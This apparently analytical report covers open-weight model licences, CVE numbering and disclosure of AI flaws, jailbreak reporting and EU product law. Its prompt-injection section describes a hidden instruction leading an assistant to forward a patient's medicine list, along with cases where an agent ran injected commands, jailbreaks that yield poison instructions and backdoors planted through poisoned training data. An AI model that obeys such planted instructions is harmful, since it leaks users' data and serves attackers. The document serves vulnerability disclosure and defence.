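Every licence in the table for a downloadable model provides the model "as is", meaning that the recipient accepts its faults. OpenMDW disclaims any promise of "the absence of latent or other defects or errors, whether or not discoverable", and this wording seems to include hidden backdoors among the defects. Meta extends its disclaimer for Llama 3.2 to the model's outputs. Duan (2026), who drafted the ModelGo licences, wants the limitation of liability to cover outputs too, because AI agents now write code and run it automatically.

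Such a clause can exclude much of the liability between the parties to a licence. If the base model gave wrong doses, the modifier usually couldn't claim that the developer had implicitly promised a model fit for medical use. But the user in hospital never accepted a model licence, so the clause doesn't by itself prevent him from suing the developer. Chestek (2026), a lawyer who commented on OpenMDW in the OSI's review, notes that a licensor can face liability for a licensee's conduct despite these disclaimers.

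Many legal systems refuse to enforce clauses that exclude liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and some do the same for gross negligence or personal injury. This helps explain why Meta's disclaimer begins "unless required by applicable law". A developer that advertises its model as reliable for medical dosing can't safely disclaim that promise in the licence. Exemptions for open-source suppliers, such as those in EU law, come from legislation, not from the licence's disclaimer.

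The integrator may therefore have to compensate the user and be unable to recover anything from the companies above it in the supply chain. To avoid this, it has to find someone willing to give a warranty, probably for a fee. Apache 2.0 explicitly allows distributors to sell warranties on their own responsibility, so a hosting company could test a model, warrant it and charge for taking on the risk. The only indemnity in the Llama 4 licence is one the licensee gives to Meta.

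Chestek objects mainly to another part of OpenMDW, which makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model and for any checks on it. Users can't clear the rights to training data that nobody has disclosed. She argues that if a court read the clause as a duty, a developer facing a lawsuit could declare that the integrator had broken the licence, and the integrator might lose its whole business. Sado (2026) replied that the clause is more naturally read as allocating risk than as creating a duty. That seems the better reading, since the clause sits among the disclaimers. But Chestek's reading isn't far-fetched, because the licence grants its permissions "subject to your compliance with this agreement". One extra sentence in the licence could rule her reading out.

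OpenMDW also withdraws permission from anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. A novelist who found her books in the training data would have to stop using the model before going to court. The clause wouldn't affect someone who sued over an injury. A Linux Foundation reply in *For Approval* defends the clause by citing SCO, a company that claimed the Linux kernel infringed its rights while continuing to distribute it. Dolan adds that the OSI has approved a comparable clause in a licence from OCLC Research. According to Duan, one of the ModelGo licences has no termination clause and the other ends only over patent suits.

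### Restrictions or standard open licences

Developers who want restrictions can reasonably argue that release is their last chance to set conditions, because they can't recall published weights. By banning surveillance or medical advice, a developer tells honest users which uses it considers dangerous and gives a hub grounds to remove a derivative made for that purpose. A size threshold lets small companies use a model free of charge while the developer's largest competitors have to negotiate.

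Supporters of standard licences reply that the restrictions exclude legitimate users and that every custom licence needs its own legal review. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* makes this case and names Meta among the companies that collaborated on OpenMDW. The ModelGo submission to the OSI criticises a Llama licence term that barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. It also points out that Creative Commons licences, which some developers use instead, don't grant patent rights.

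The OSI's Open Source AI Definition requires more than a permissive licence. The OSI released version 1.0 in October 2024, after about two years of research and workshops, according to FOSS Force. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release all the data, and some critics think this makes the definition too weak.

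Llama and RAIL models don't qualify as open source AI, because their licences restrict who may use them or for what. A model under the MIT or OpenMDW licence can also fail to qualify if its developer publishes only the weights. For engineers investigating a flaw, information about the training data may be more useful than the licence, since permission to modify a model doesn't help them find the examples that caused the flaw.

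McCoy Smith of the OSI's licensing committee said, in a message quoted by Dolan, that the OSI judges AI licences against both this definition and its older one for software. The standard is still unsettled. In the same exchange, Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, pointed out that the OSI also requires a licence to provide "software freedom", and Luis Villa, another lawyer, objected that the OSI has never defined the term. The argument over OpenMDW was still going on at the end of August. By then, Duan had waited more than half a year for a decision on ModelGo, which Smith had put on the agenda for the board's September meeting.

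Standard permissive licences make flaws easier to find and fix than restrictive ones do, because researchers can test without worrying about a use policy and anyone can distribute a repaired copy. Restrictions work best on identifiable companies that read licences and have something to lose. A ban on medical advice might well have stopped the tablet app, but only if the modifier and the repackager had both passed it on.

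## Reporting and numbering vulnerabilities in models and APIs

None of the common licences for downloadable models requires the developer to warn anyone about a flaw. Security researchers and software makers have developed a voluntary system for reporting flaws and a public numbering system called CVE. Some makers must also by law report certain flaws to the authorities. The voluntary system works fairly well for faulty code. It's much less clear how it should handle a flaw in a model's weights, and the people involved disagree about whether such a flaw should get a CVE number.

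### An ordinary disclosure

A researcher might notice a flaw in a free program that loads model files: if a file's header understates the size of a table of weights, the program writes past the end of the memory it set aside for the table. An attacker could use this to run code on the computer of anyone who opens such a file. The researcher writes a report and sends it privately to the program's maintainers, along with a small file that triggers the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher then keeps the flaw private until it is fixed or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed.

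The maintainers reproduce the flaw and request a CVE identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign identifiers within a stated scope. A large software company is often the CNA for its own products. Smaller projects can go to a CNA that covers open-source code, such as GitHub, and a CNA of last resort handles products that no other CNA covers. The CNA first reserves the identifier, so that everyone working on the flaw can refer to it while the details stay private. Once the maintainers release a corrected version, the CNA publishes a record that lists the product, the affected versions, the type of weakness and usually a severity score. Companies can then search their SBOMs for the affected versions.

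Researchers and vendors sometimes disagree about whether there is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a dispute between a vendor with its own CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and a second CNA acting for a researcher. The dispute went to MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE system, and the second CNA, which had raised it, ultimately published a record. So a vendor can't always keep a reported issue from getting a CVE number by refusing to assign one.

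A flaw in a loading program, such as CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch, fits this process easily. The program has a name and version numbers, a programmer can correct the faulty line, and users know they are safe once they have the new version.

### Prompt injection in a hosted product

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Suppose the integrator in the medicine example also offers an online assistant that reads messages from pharmacies and keeps a list of each patient's medicines. An attacker sends a message containing a request, written in white letters on a white background, to forward the list to an outside address, and the assistant forwards the list.

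This kind of weakness has a standard name in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of flaw, whereas CVE numbers refer to individual flaws. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling a user's input from the developer's directives. The weakness is therefore in the product. An employee of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and a working group that looks for gaps in CWE's coverage of AI gave feedback on it. According to the entry's guidance, jailbreaks and prompts built from third-party text that the product shouldn't have trusted may have a different root cause, so the pharmacy message might belong under another entry.

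By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited entry 1427. At least one citation looks like a mistake, since it concerns a badly specified library call that lets users of an IBM operating system gain administrator rights. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a clearer example, a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (a discussion of a bug or task). Many companies run GitLab on their own servers, so to be safe they had to install one of the versions listed in the CVE record (17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2).

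If a product runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix it for everyone, so a CVE number seems less necessary. Under a policy dated 20 November, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not to server-side issues. Amazon, however, assigned a number to a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding service (CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November 2026). An attacker could run commands in a customer's workspace by getting the AI agent to repeat crafted content. Amazon had already fixed the flaw, and according to the record, customers don't need to do anything.

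The number is still useful because the record gives the dates on which the service was vulnerable, from 18 May to 30 October. A customer that finds an unexplained command from August in its logs has a possible explanation. Participants in a September CVE board meeting made a similar point, noting that information about a fix may not be enough if customers also need to investigate (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). OpenAI's policy saves work, but customers may never learn that they had a reason to investigate.

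Amazon rated the Kiro flaw 8.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score has two parts. The first measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read data, change it, or stop the system from working. Amazon marked all three as high, which counts as 0.56 each:

$$6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-0.56)^3\bigr] \approx 5.87.$$

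The second part measures how easy the attack is. The factors below mean that an attacker can reach the product over a network, that the attack is simple, that it needs no login, and that a user has to do something for it to work:

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 2.84.$$

The sum is 8.71, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth.

### A jailbreak in an open-weight model

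Suppose a researcher, testing on a home computer, finds a prompt that makes an open-weight base model and most of its derivatives explain how to produce a poison. No data leaks and nothing stops working, so all three impacts are zero. The bracket in the first formula becomes $1-(1-0)^3 = 0$, and CVSS gives a flaw with no impact an overall score of 0, however dangerous the model's answer is.

The developer probably won't assign a number either. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and directs people to separate safety channels. The exclusion appears to cover jailbreaks of OpenAI's own open-weight models, such as gpt-oss. This conflicts with OpenAI's reasons for numbering flaws in distributed software, which apply to flaws that users must act to fix, because someone who has downloaded gpt-oss would have to act to get a safer version.

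Reporting a jailbreak to a safety team may not achieve much. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for some jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so he has better contacts than most researchers. Even so, he finds that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act.

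A shared severity scale might reduce these disputes. Anthropic published an early draft of one when it made its Claude Fable 5 model available again in 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system considers what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under a scale like this, the poison recipe would no longer score zero. But the group's members include the companies whose models are rated, so outside researchers would need a say in the ratings.

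Open weights make the severity of a jailbreak harder to rate. Anyone who has the files can remove a model's refusals by further training, so a determined attacker gains less from a jailbreak of a downloaded model than from one that works on an API. The jailbreak may matter more to an integrator that relies on the model's refusals, such as the maker of a homework app for children.

### Whether a model can have a CVE number

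On 28 March 2024, members of the CVE community spent much of the day on this question at a workshop in Raleigh, North Carolina. They applied the draft new CNA rules to examples of supposed AI vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), they concluded that there was no reason not to assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE number to a model is usually a mistake. It starts from CVE's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA would then ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates one of these guarantees, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it.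 It thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no. Attackers can jailbreak any model or extract some of its training data, so numbering one would only restate that models are vulnerable to known kinds of attack.

NVIDIA compares malicious prompts to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works as it should, and the fault is in the website that passed the commands on. In the same way, a model that follows a malicious prompt is working as trained, and the surrounding application should have restricted who could send prompts or what the model could do. NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors deliberately planted through poisoned training data. Such a backdoor is in particular weight files, which users can replace, so it may deserve a vulnerability number.

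The comparison with databases is imperfect because a website can stop the database attack completely by sending user input through a separate channel that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no such channel, and the CWE entry acknowledges that a model often cannot distinguish malicious text from other text. An application developer can limit the damage from prompt injection but usually can't rule it out, so it seems unfair to place the whole fault in the application.

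Some jailbreaks also affect certain models more than others. Chang and colleagues found that models with the same parent have almost the same weak points, while models from separate pretraining runs differ noticeably. People who use a particular family would therefore benefit from knowing its weaknesses. The Kiro record comes close to providing this information. It lists Kiro Web as the only affected product, but its description names several models the attack may work on, including DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next.

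NVIDIA has a stronger practical case. People can reword a jailbreak endlessly, and it's hard to say when two prompts exploit the same flaw. That difficulty will matter more if the CVE board carries out its September 2026 plan to make "one vulnerability per number" a requirement instead of a recommendation. A CNA probably couldn't then put every jailbreak of a model under one number, and giving each prompt its own number would make the list useless.

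The CVE program's AI working group tried to settle some of this in a playbook for organisations that release AI products. On 1 October 2025 it presented the board with a draft covering issues including prompt injection and flaws in loading models. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. No published version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so CNAs still have to decide hard cases for themselves.

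These positions differ less than they seem to. The workshop concluded that CNAs can number flaws in models. The working group concluded that CNAs will mostly find flaws elsewhere, and NVIDIA concluded that planted backdoors may be an exception. Existing records fit the working group's view. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, and found that 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. About two thirds of those involved traditional vulnerabilities. The agents may have misclassified some records, but not enough to hide many flaws in models.

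A flaw in a model could reasonably be given a number if someone can reproduce it in named weights and users can respond to it, for example by switching to another version. A planted backdoor would qualify, and a jailbreak might too if it works reliably on one model family and a later release fixes it. The general tendency of models to follow bad instructions would not qualify, and neither would the wrong dose in the medicine example, unless an attacker could cause it on purpose.

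### What companies accept

Company policies decide most of these questions in practice. OpenAI is the CNA for its own products. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and asks researchers not to publish details while it works on a fix. It won't number misconfigurations or flaws that nobody could exploit. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Anthropic may number vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This scope includes hosted services, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic will number flaws in them.

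The broadest survey of such policies is by Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They checked 264 companies from the market researcher Gartner's lists of AI products and found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms.

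Only 48 companies mentioned AI-specific flaws. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies included or excluded each kind.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its API) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
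| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but companies clearly prefer reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix fully. Meta excluded some reports because nobody could consistently reproduce the behaviour. Under that rule, if the medicine model gave the wrong dose once in 200 answers, an engineer who repeated the question 20 times would probably never see the error and might close the report.

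Thirty-three of the bounty programmes had public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional vulnerability.

Piao and colleagues classed nine companies as active supporters of AI reports. They include Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all publish open weights, as well as Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google has a separate reward programme for reports of abuse, and Microsoft publishes its own severity table for AI flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gleave, since a company can welcome reports about AI without offering a useful way to report jailbreaks. NVIDIA, which also publishes open weights, accepts security reports about any of its products by form or email.

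The survey covers what companies promise in their policies and does not examine how they respond to reports. Its sample of commercial products also leaves out most of the people who make derivatives. Someone who modifies models at a small company or repackages them under a pseudonym is unlikely to have any such policy, and a researcher who finds a flaw in their files can often report it only on the hub's public discussion page, which would reveal the flaw to everyone.

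### Safe harbour

A researcher who attacks an API may break its terms of service and, in some countries, a law against unauthorised computer access. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that don't. The companies that mention AI also tend to have more thorough policies, so their interest in AI may not explain the difference.

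The rules attached to such promises can be vague. One policy in the survey prohibits "Any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems". Researchers can't know what an unusual prompt will do, so cautious researchers might not test at all. Many policies also require researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If the tablet app's online assistant ran on a model from a separate API host, the integrator could promise not to sue, but the host could still close the researcher's account or complain to the police. Researchers who test downloaded weights on their own computers avoid the problem of unauthorised access, though licence terms such as Meta's ban on circumventing safeguards may still bind them.

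### Proposals for coordinated flaw disclosure

Some researchers want to extend coordinated disclosure to harmful behaviour that isn't a security vulnerability, such as showing bias or giving the wrong dose. They call this coordinated flaw disclosure. For problems such as bias and misuse, Piao and colleagues cite calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain.

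With a shared form, a researcher could send the same report to several companies, and each would have what it needs to repeat the test. For the medicine model, the researcher would enter the hash of the 4-bit file, the exact question, the sampling settings and the results, for example four wrong answers in 800 attempts, and would list any other models they had tried. If a flaw appears only occasionally, a complete record of attempts would help the developer see how many times to repeat the question.

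An adjudication panel would deal with disputes like those Gleave describes. Its members would be independent of both sides and compare the model's behaviour with what the developer has published about its intended use. The wrong dose is clearly a flaw if the model card recommends the model for medical questions, but if the card warns against medical use, the panel might decide that whoever modified the model is at fault. A developer could try to avoid unfavourable rulings by promising as little as possible on its model card, so the panel would also need its own minimum standards.

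The proposals also include a safe harbour for good-faith research of this kind and a requirement to notify every provider whose models have the flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others, and at present the finder has to contact each company separately. A central coordinator could take one report and pass it to all of them. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but its members are large developers, so the agreement probably doesn't help the many smaller companies that build on their models.

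The wider scope is the most contentious part. Security teams can usually agree on whether an attacker read a private file, but people disagree in good faith about what counts as bias, and a bounty for biased answers could attract thousands of reports. It's also unclear who would pay for the panel and why developers would accept its decisions. Even if compliance were voluntary, published rulings could have some influence because integrators could consider them when choosing a model.

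Without such a system, the public mostly learns of harmful behaviour after it has hurt someone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with contributions from journalists, users and researchers, had 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of them to companies in their sample and found that most concerned content safety, while company policies and academic research concentrated on technical attacks. The database could record that a medicine app put a user in hospital, but a company couldn't match that entry against its inventory, because entries describe events and don't list affected versions as a CVE record can.

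### Who hears about a flawed base model

Suppose the jailbreak researcher has reached the developer of the base model, who takes the report seriously. The model has hundreds of derivatives with different owners, and nobody in the ordinary process is responsible for telling those owners. With software, companies usually learn of a vulnerability by matching a public record against their inventories, but the matching often fails. The CVE Program (2026) reports, in notes on a 30 July 2026 forum, that Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers as an obstacle to finding affected products. Olandt suggested putting a package URL for the original source in each SBOM, so that companies could search for it directly. A derivative's record could link to its base model in the same way.

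The developer could write privately to every owner it can find, but with hundreds of recipients, the vulnerability would probably leak before the agreed date. If there are 300 owners and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping quiet until then, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Many owners are also anonymous, and an attacker could become one by uploading a derivative.

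It would be more practical for the developer to begin by contacting the hub, the main API hosts and a few large repackagers such as Unsloth, because downloads are so concentrated that this would cover most of them. They could test their versions and prepare filters before anyone published the jailbreak. The hub could then post a notice on every repository that names the base model, and perhaps also on those that a weight test identifies as likely derivatives. The first notice could tell owners that the base model has a weakness in its refusals, without including the prompt, and offer a test that runs on the hub and reports only whether their version has the same weakness.

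This would still miss private copies and apps like the tablet reminder, whose integrator may not watch the hub. The integrator would have to record the model's ancestry and subscribe to notices about the base model. Some owners would ignore the notice, and others lack the skill to retrain a model. Owners who can't retrain the model could at least withdraw it or add a warning to the model card.

When a model has a planted backdoor, the developer should announce the affected versions as early as possible so that users can protect themselves by switching to a clean model. Attackers can use the trigger as soon as they learn it, so the developer should keep it private for longer. A public warning is less useful for an ordinary jailbreak because there may be no clean version to switch to.

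### The load from AI-found bugs

The people who handle vulnerability reports already have more than they can manage, partly because AI models have become good at finding flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Callahan reports that by 22 May it had disclosed 1,596, of which 97 were patched, or about 6%. The patched share doubled between those dates, but the number of disclosed vulnerabilities with no known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these are recent, and maintainers may have fixed others but not yet released the fix.

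Human review is the slowest step at Anthropic's end. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates the models had produced, and judged 94.2% of those they checked to be real. Anthropic and the firms then reported 1,862 of the reviewed findings. The other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. If 5.8% of the unchecked reports were also wrong, maintainers would have received nearly 190 false alarms. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the reviewed findings weren't a random sample.

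Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding's details, in some cases before telling the maintainer, so anyone can later confirm the details haven't changed. Researchers who find jailbreaks could use the same method to prove they found one first without revealing the prompt.

Extra reports also come from sources other than Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives an average of 174 new CVE records a day in the first months of 2026, up from 132 in 2025. Participants in the July forum described tenfold increases in the reports they receive, along with duplicates, exaggerated severity and polished reports of flaws that didn't exist. They said AI helps them write records and reproduce flaws, but not enough to make up for the volume. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security warned against panic, since only a small fraction of published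 vulnerabilities need urgent action. That is a fair point about the risk to users, but maintainers still have to read the reports to find the urgent ones.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that lets frontier AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce and, where feasible, a proposed fix. The company may not number flaws in products whose supplier is itself a CNA. For other products, it must contact the supplier first and can publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. Few volunteer maintainers could fix a serious flaw in three days, so whether flaws are published before they are fixed will depend largely on how participants interpret the pilot's rule to minimise avoidable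 exposure before a fix exists.

The trial leaves the ordinary CNA rules unchanged, according to the CVE Program's board minutes for 5 August 2026. The minutes for 19 August show that the board was still discussing duplicate findings and who should get credit for flaws that AI finds. The trial does not deal with jailbreaks or the other disputed flaws in models.

All this makes it a bad time to ask the same people to accept many new kinds of report. A separate channel for model behaviour, with its own staff, would avoid adding to their queue, but somebody would still have to decide who is responsible for each report. Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the July forum that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the number. Model hubs have the same problem with models whose uploaders have lost interest. If the repackager lost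 interest, for example, the 4-bit copy could still have thousands of users but nobody to answer a report about it.

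## Who is responsible under European Union law

When an uploader has lost interest in a model, someone else may still have a legal duty to deal with its flaws. Three EU laws matter most: the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for digital products; the AI Act, which regulates AI models and the systems built on them; and the Product Liability Directive, which determines who must compensate people injured by defective products. Each law has its own test of responsibility, so a company can have duties under one but not another.

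### Manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that supplies the product commercially under its own name. Supply can be commercial even if the product is free, for example when the maker uses it to sell other services.

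The integrator in the medicine example is a manufacturer. The European Commission approved guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under this guidance anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if they bought or adapted the components. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but national authorities will probably follow it.

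A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it uses other people's components. The act's preamble suggests checking for a CE marking (the label that shows a product meets EU rules), reviewing the component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases or running extra tests. The integrator would learn very little about the repackager's 4-bit file from the first three checks, so it would have to rely on testing. A pseudonymous account is unlikely to have added a CE marking or published regular updates, and vulnerability databases rarely include flaws in weights.

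The Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to the tablet app. The act exempts products covered by the EU's medical device rules, because those rules have their own security requirements. An app that only reminds people to take their tablets probably isn't a medical device, but one that its maker promotes as a source of dosing advice may well be. The rest of this discussion of the act assumes that the integrator sells the app as a reminder and that the medical device rules don't apply.

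### Downloaded software and remote services

Under the guidance, software is a product if the user obtains it and runs it on their own systems. A phone app qualifies, but a web application used only through a browser generally doesn't, because the act regulates products supplied to users and a website visitor receives a service. Browser extensions count as products because they run on the user's device, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu.

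Remote software is covered as part of a product if the processing happens at a distance, the product needs that processing for one of its functions, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. If the tablet app sent questions to a server program written by the integrator, that program would be part of the product. A general-purpose API model from another company usually wouldn't be, because the integrator isn't responsible for its development.

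The integrator still has to design the app with the API's risks in mind. The draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) explains that manufacturers don't have to control outside systems but must protect the product against them. For example, the integrator could prevent the app from sending a patient's list of medicines to a new address without the patient's approval, whatever the model's reply contains.

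The integrator is the manufacturer whether it uses an API or an open-weight model, but the choice can affect who is responsible for vulnerabilities in the model. If the weights are on the phone, they are part of the product, and the integrator has to deal with vulnerabilities in them. If the integrator uses an API, the API provider may instead have duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, which covers cloud providers of medium size and above. The law firm CMS, by contrast, argues that the choice has little effect on the legal position.

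### Reporting since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from the Italian consultancy noze, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, and the one on a severe incident within a month.

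Suppose somebody planted a backdoor in the modifier's training data, and criminals use it to make the tablet app show links to a fake pharmacy. The integrator's engineers learn of this at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October. They must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If they release a corrected version on 19 October, the final report is due by 2 November. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

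Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) points out that these duties cover products already on the market. They also continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But if another company uses the same model in an app that nobody has attacked, it doesn't have to report the backdoor.

This act concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so the integrator wouldn't have to report the wrong dose if the model produced it without an attacker's involvement. Nobody would have a duty to tell ENISA, even if the error put a user in hospital.

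### The remaining duties from December 2027

The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess a product's security risks, meet the act's security requirements, keep technical documentation and an SBOM, and add the CE marking. Makers of most ordinary apps can assess their own compliance, using harmonised technical standards where they exist. Breaches of the main requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

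The act will also require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities, including those in components, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If the integrator finds a vulnerability in the repackager's file, it must normally report it to whoever maintains the file. If there is no longer a maintainer, the integrator does not have to report the vulnerability but must still deal with it.

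Apps first sold before that date are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Even then, only the modified part has to comply, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had asked for this change.

### Whether weights are software

The developer, the modifier and the repackager publish model files rather than finished apps. Whether the act applies to them depends partly on whether a file of weights is software, which the act defines as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code".

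In the March draft, the European Commission explained that computer code generally means either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code written in a programming language. Weights are neither, so on this reading someone who publishes only a safetensors file hasn't published software.

There are arguments the other way. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026) interprets the definition as covering all code that lets someone give orders to a computer. Weights largely determine what the program running them does, even though they don't give orders themselves. The Commission's draft also treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product, because the printer can't work without them. A model and the program running it depend on each other in a similar way, although different people often publish them.

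Many model repositories also contain some code. *Open source and AI*, by inno³, infers from the AI Act that a model consists of its architecture, its weights and the code needed to run it. A repository with all three is easier to classify as software than a file of weights alone. A pickle file is also easier to classify as software than a safetensors file, because it contains instructions. The Commission's definition of code seems to let a publisher escape the act by switching to the safer format, which would be an odd result.

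The narrow reading fits the text better, at least for weights published on their own. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may cover the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance. The integrator's position is the same under either reading, because weights inside an app are part of the app.

### Open weights and open-source stewards

The act has lighter rules for free and open-source software. To qualify, a publisher must use a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software, and must openly share its source code. According to Orrick, the final guidance requires the code to be available to the public, not just to paying customers.

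It isn't obvious what counts as a model's source code. It could be the short program that runs the model, which is often public. It could be the training program and data, which somebody would need to rebuild the model. Few developers publish the data, so most open-weight models would then fail the test. Or it could be the weights, because people modify a model by changing them. The reasoning in the draft guidance gives this last view some support. The Commission wanted source code to be available because people usually can't modify software without it. They can, however, fine-tune a model without its training data. But calling weights source code would contradict the Commission's description of source code as instructions in a programming language.

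If a developer publishes weights under Apache 2.0 and earns nothing from them, its duties under the act therefore depend on whether the weights count as software and, if so, as open source. If they aren't software, it has no duties. If they are open-source software, it has light duties at most. If they are software but not open source, it can't use the open-source exemption, and may be a manufacturer if a court sees the free release as part of its business. This last case is more likely under restrictive terms such as Llama's, because the licence itself would not qualify as open source.

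Open-source software stewards have light duties. A steward is an organisation that doesn't sell the software but gives lasting support to its development for commercial use. It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities if its own engineers work on the software. Stewards don't face fines. Under the draft, a company that uses an open-source component in its paid products and also publishes that component for free is a steward of the published version. By analogy, a developer that sells API access and gives away the weights would probably be a steward too, if the weights qualify.

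Only organisations can be stewards, so an individual repackager who charges nothing has no duties. Hosting files doesn't by itself make a hub a distributor, but it might make the hub a steward, because the act's preamble lists hosting among the kinds of support that stewards provide. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the Commission didn't exempt organisations whose support is only incidental.

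### Fine-tuning as a substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product already on the market and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. CMS regards fine-tuning as "a strong indicator" of a substantial modification.

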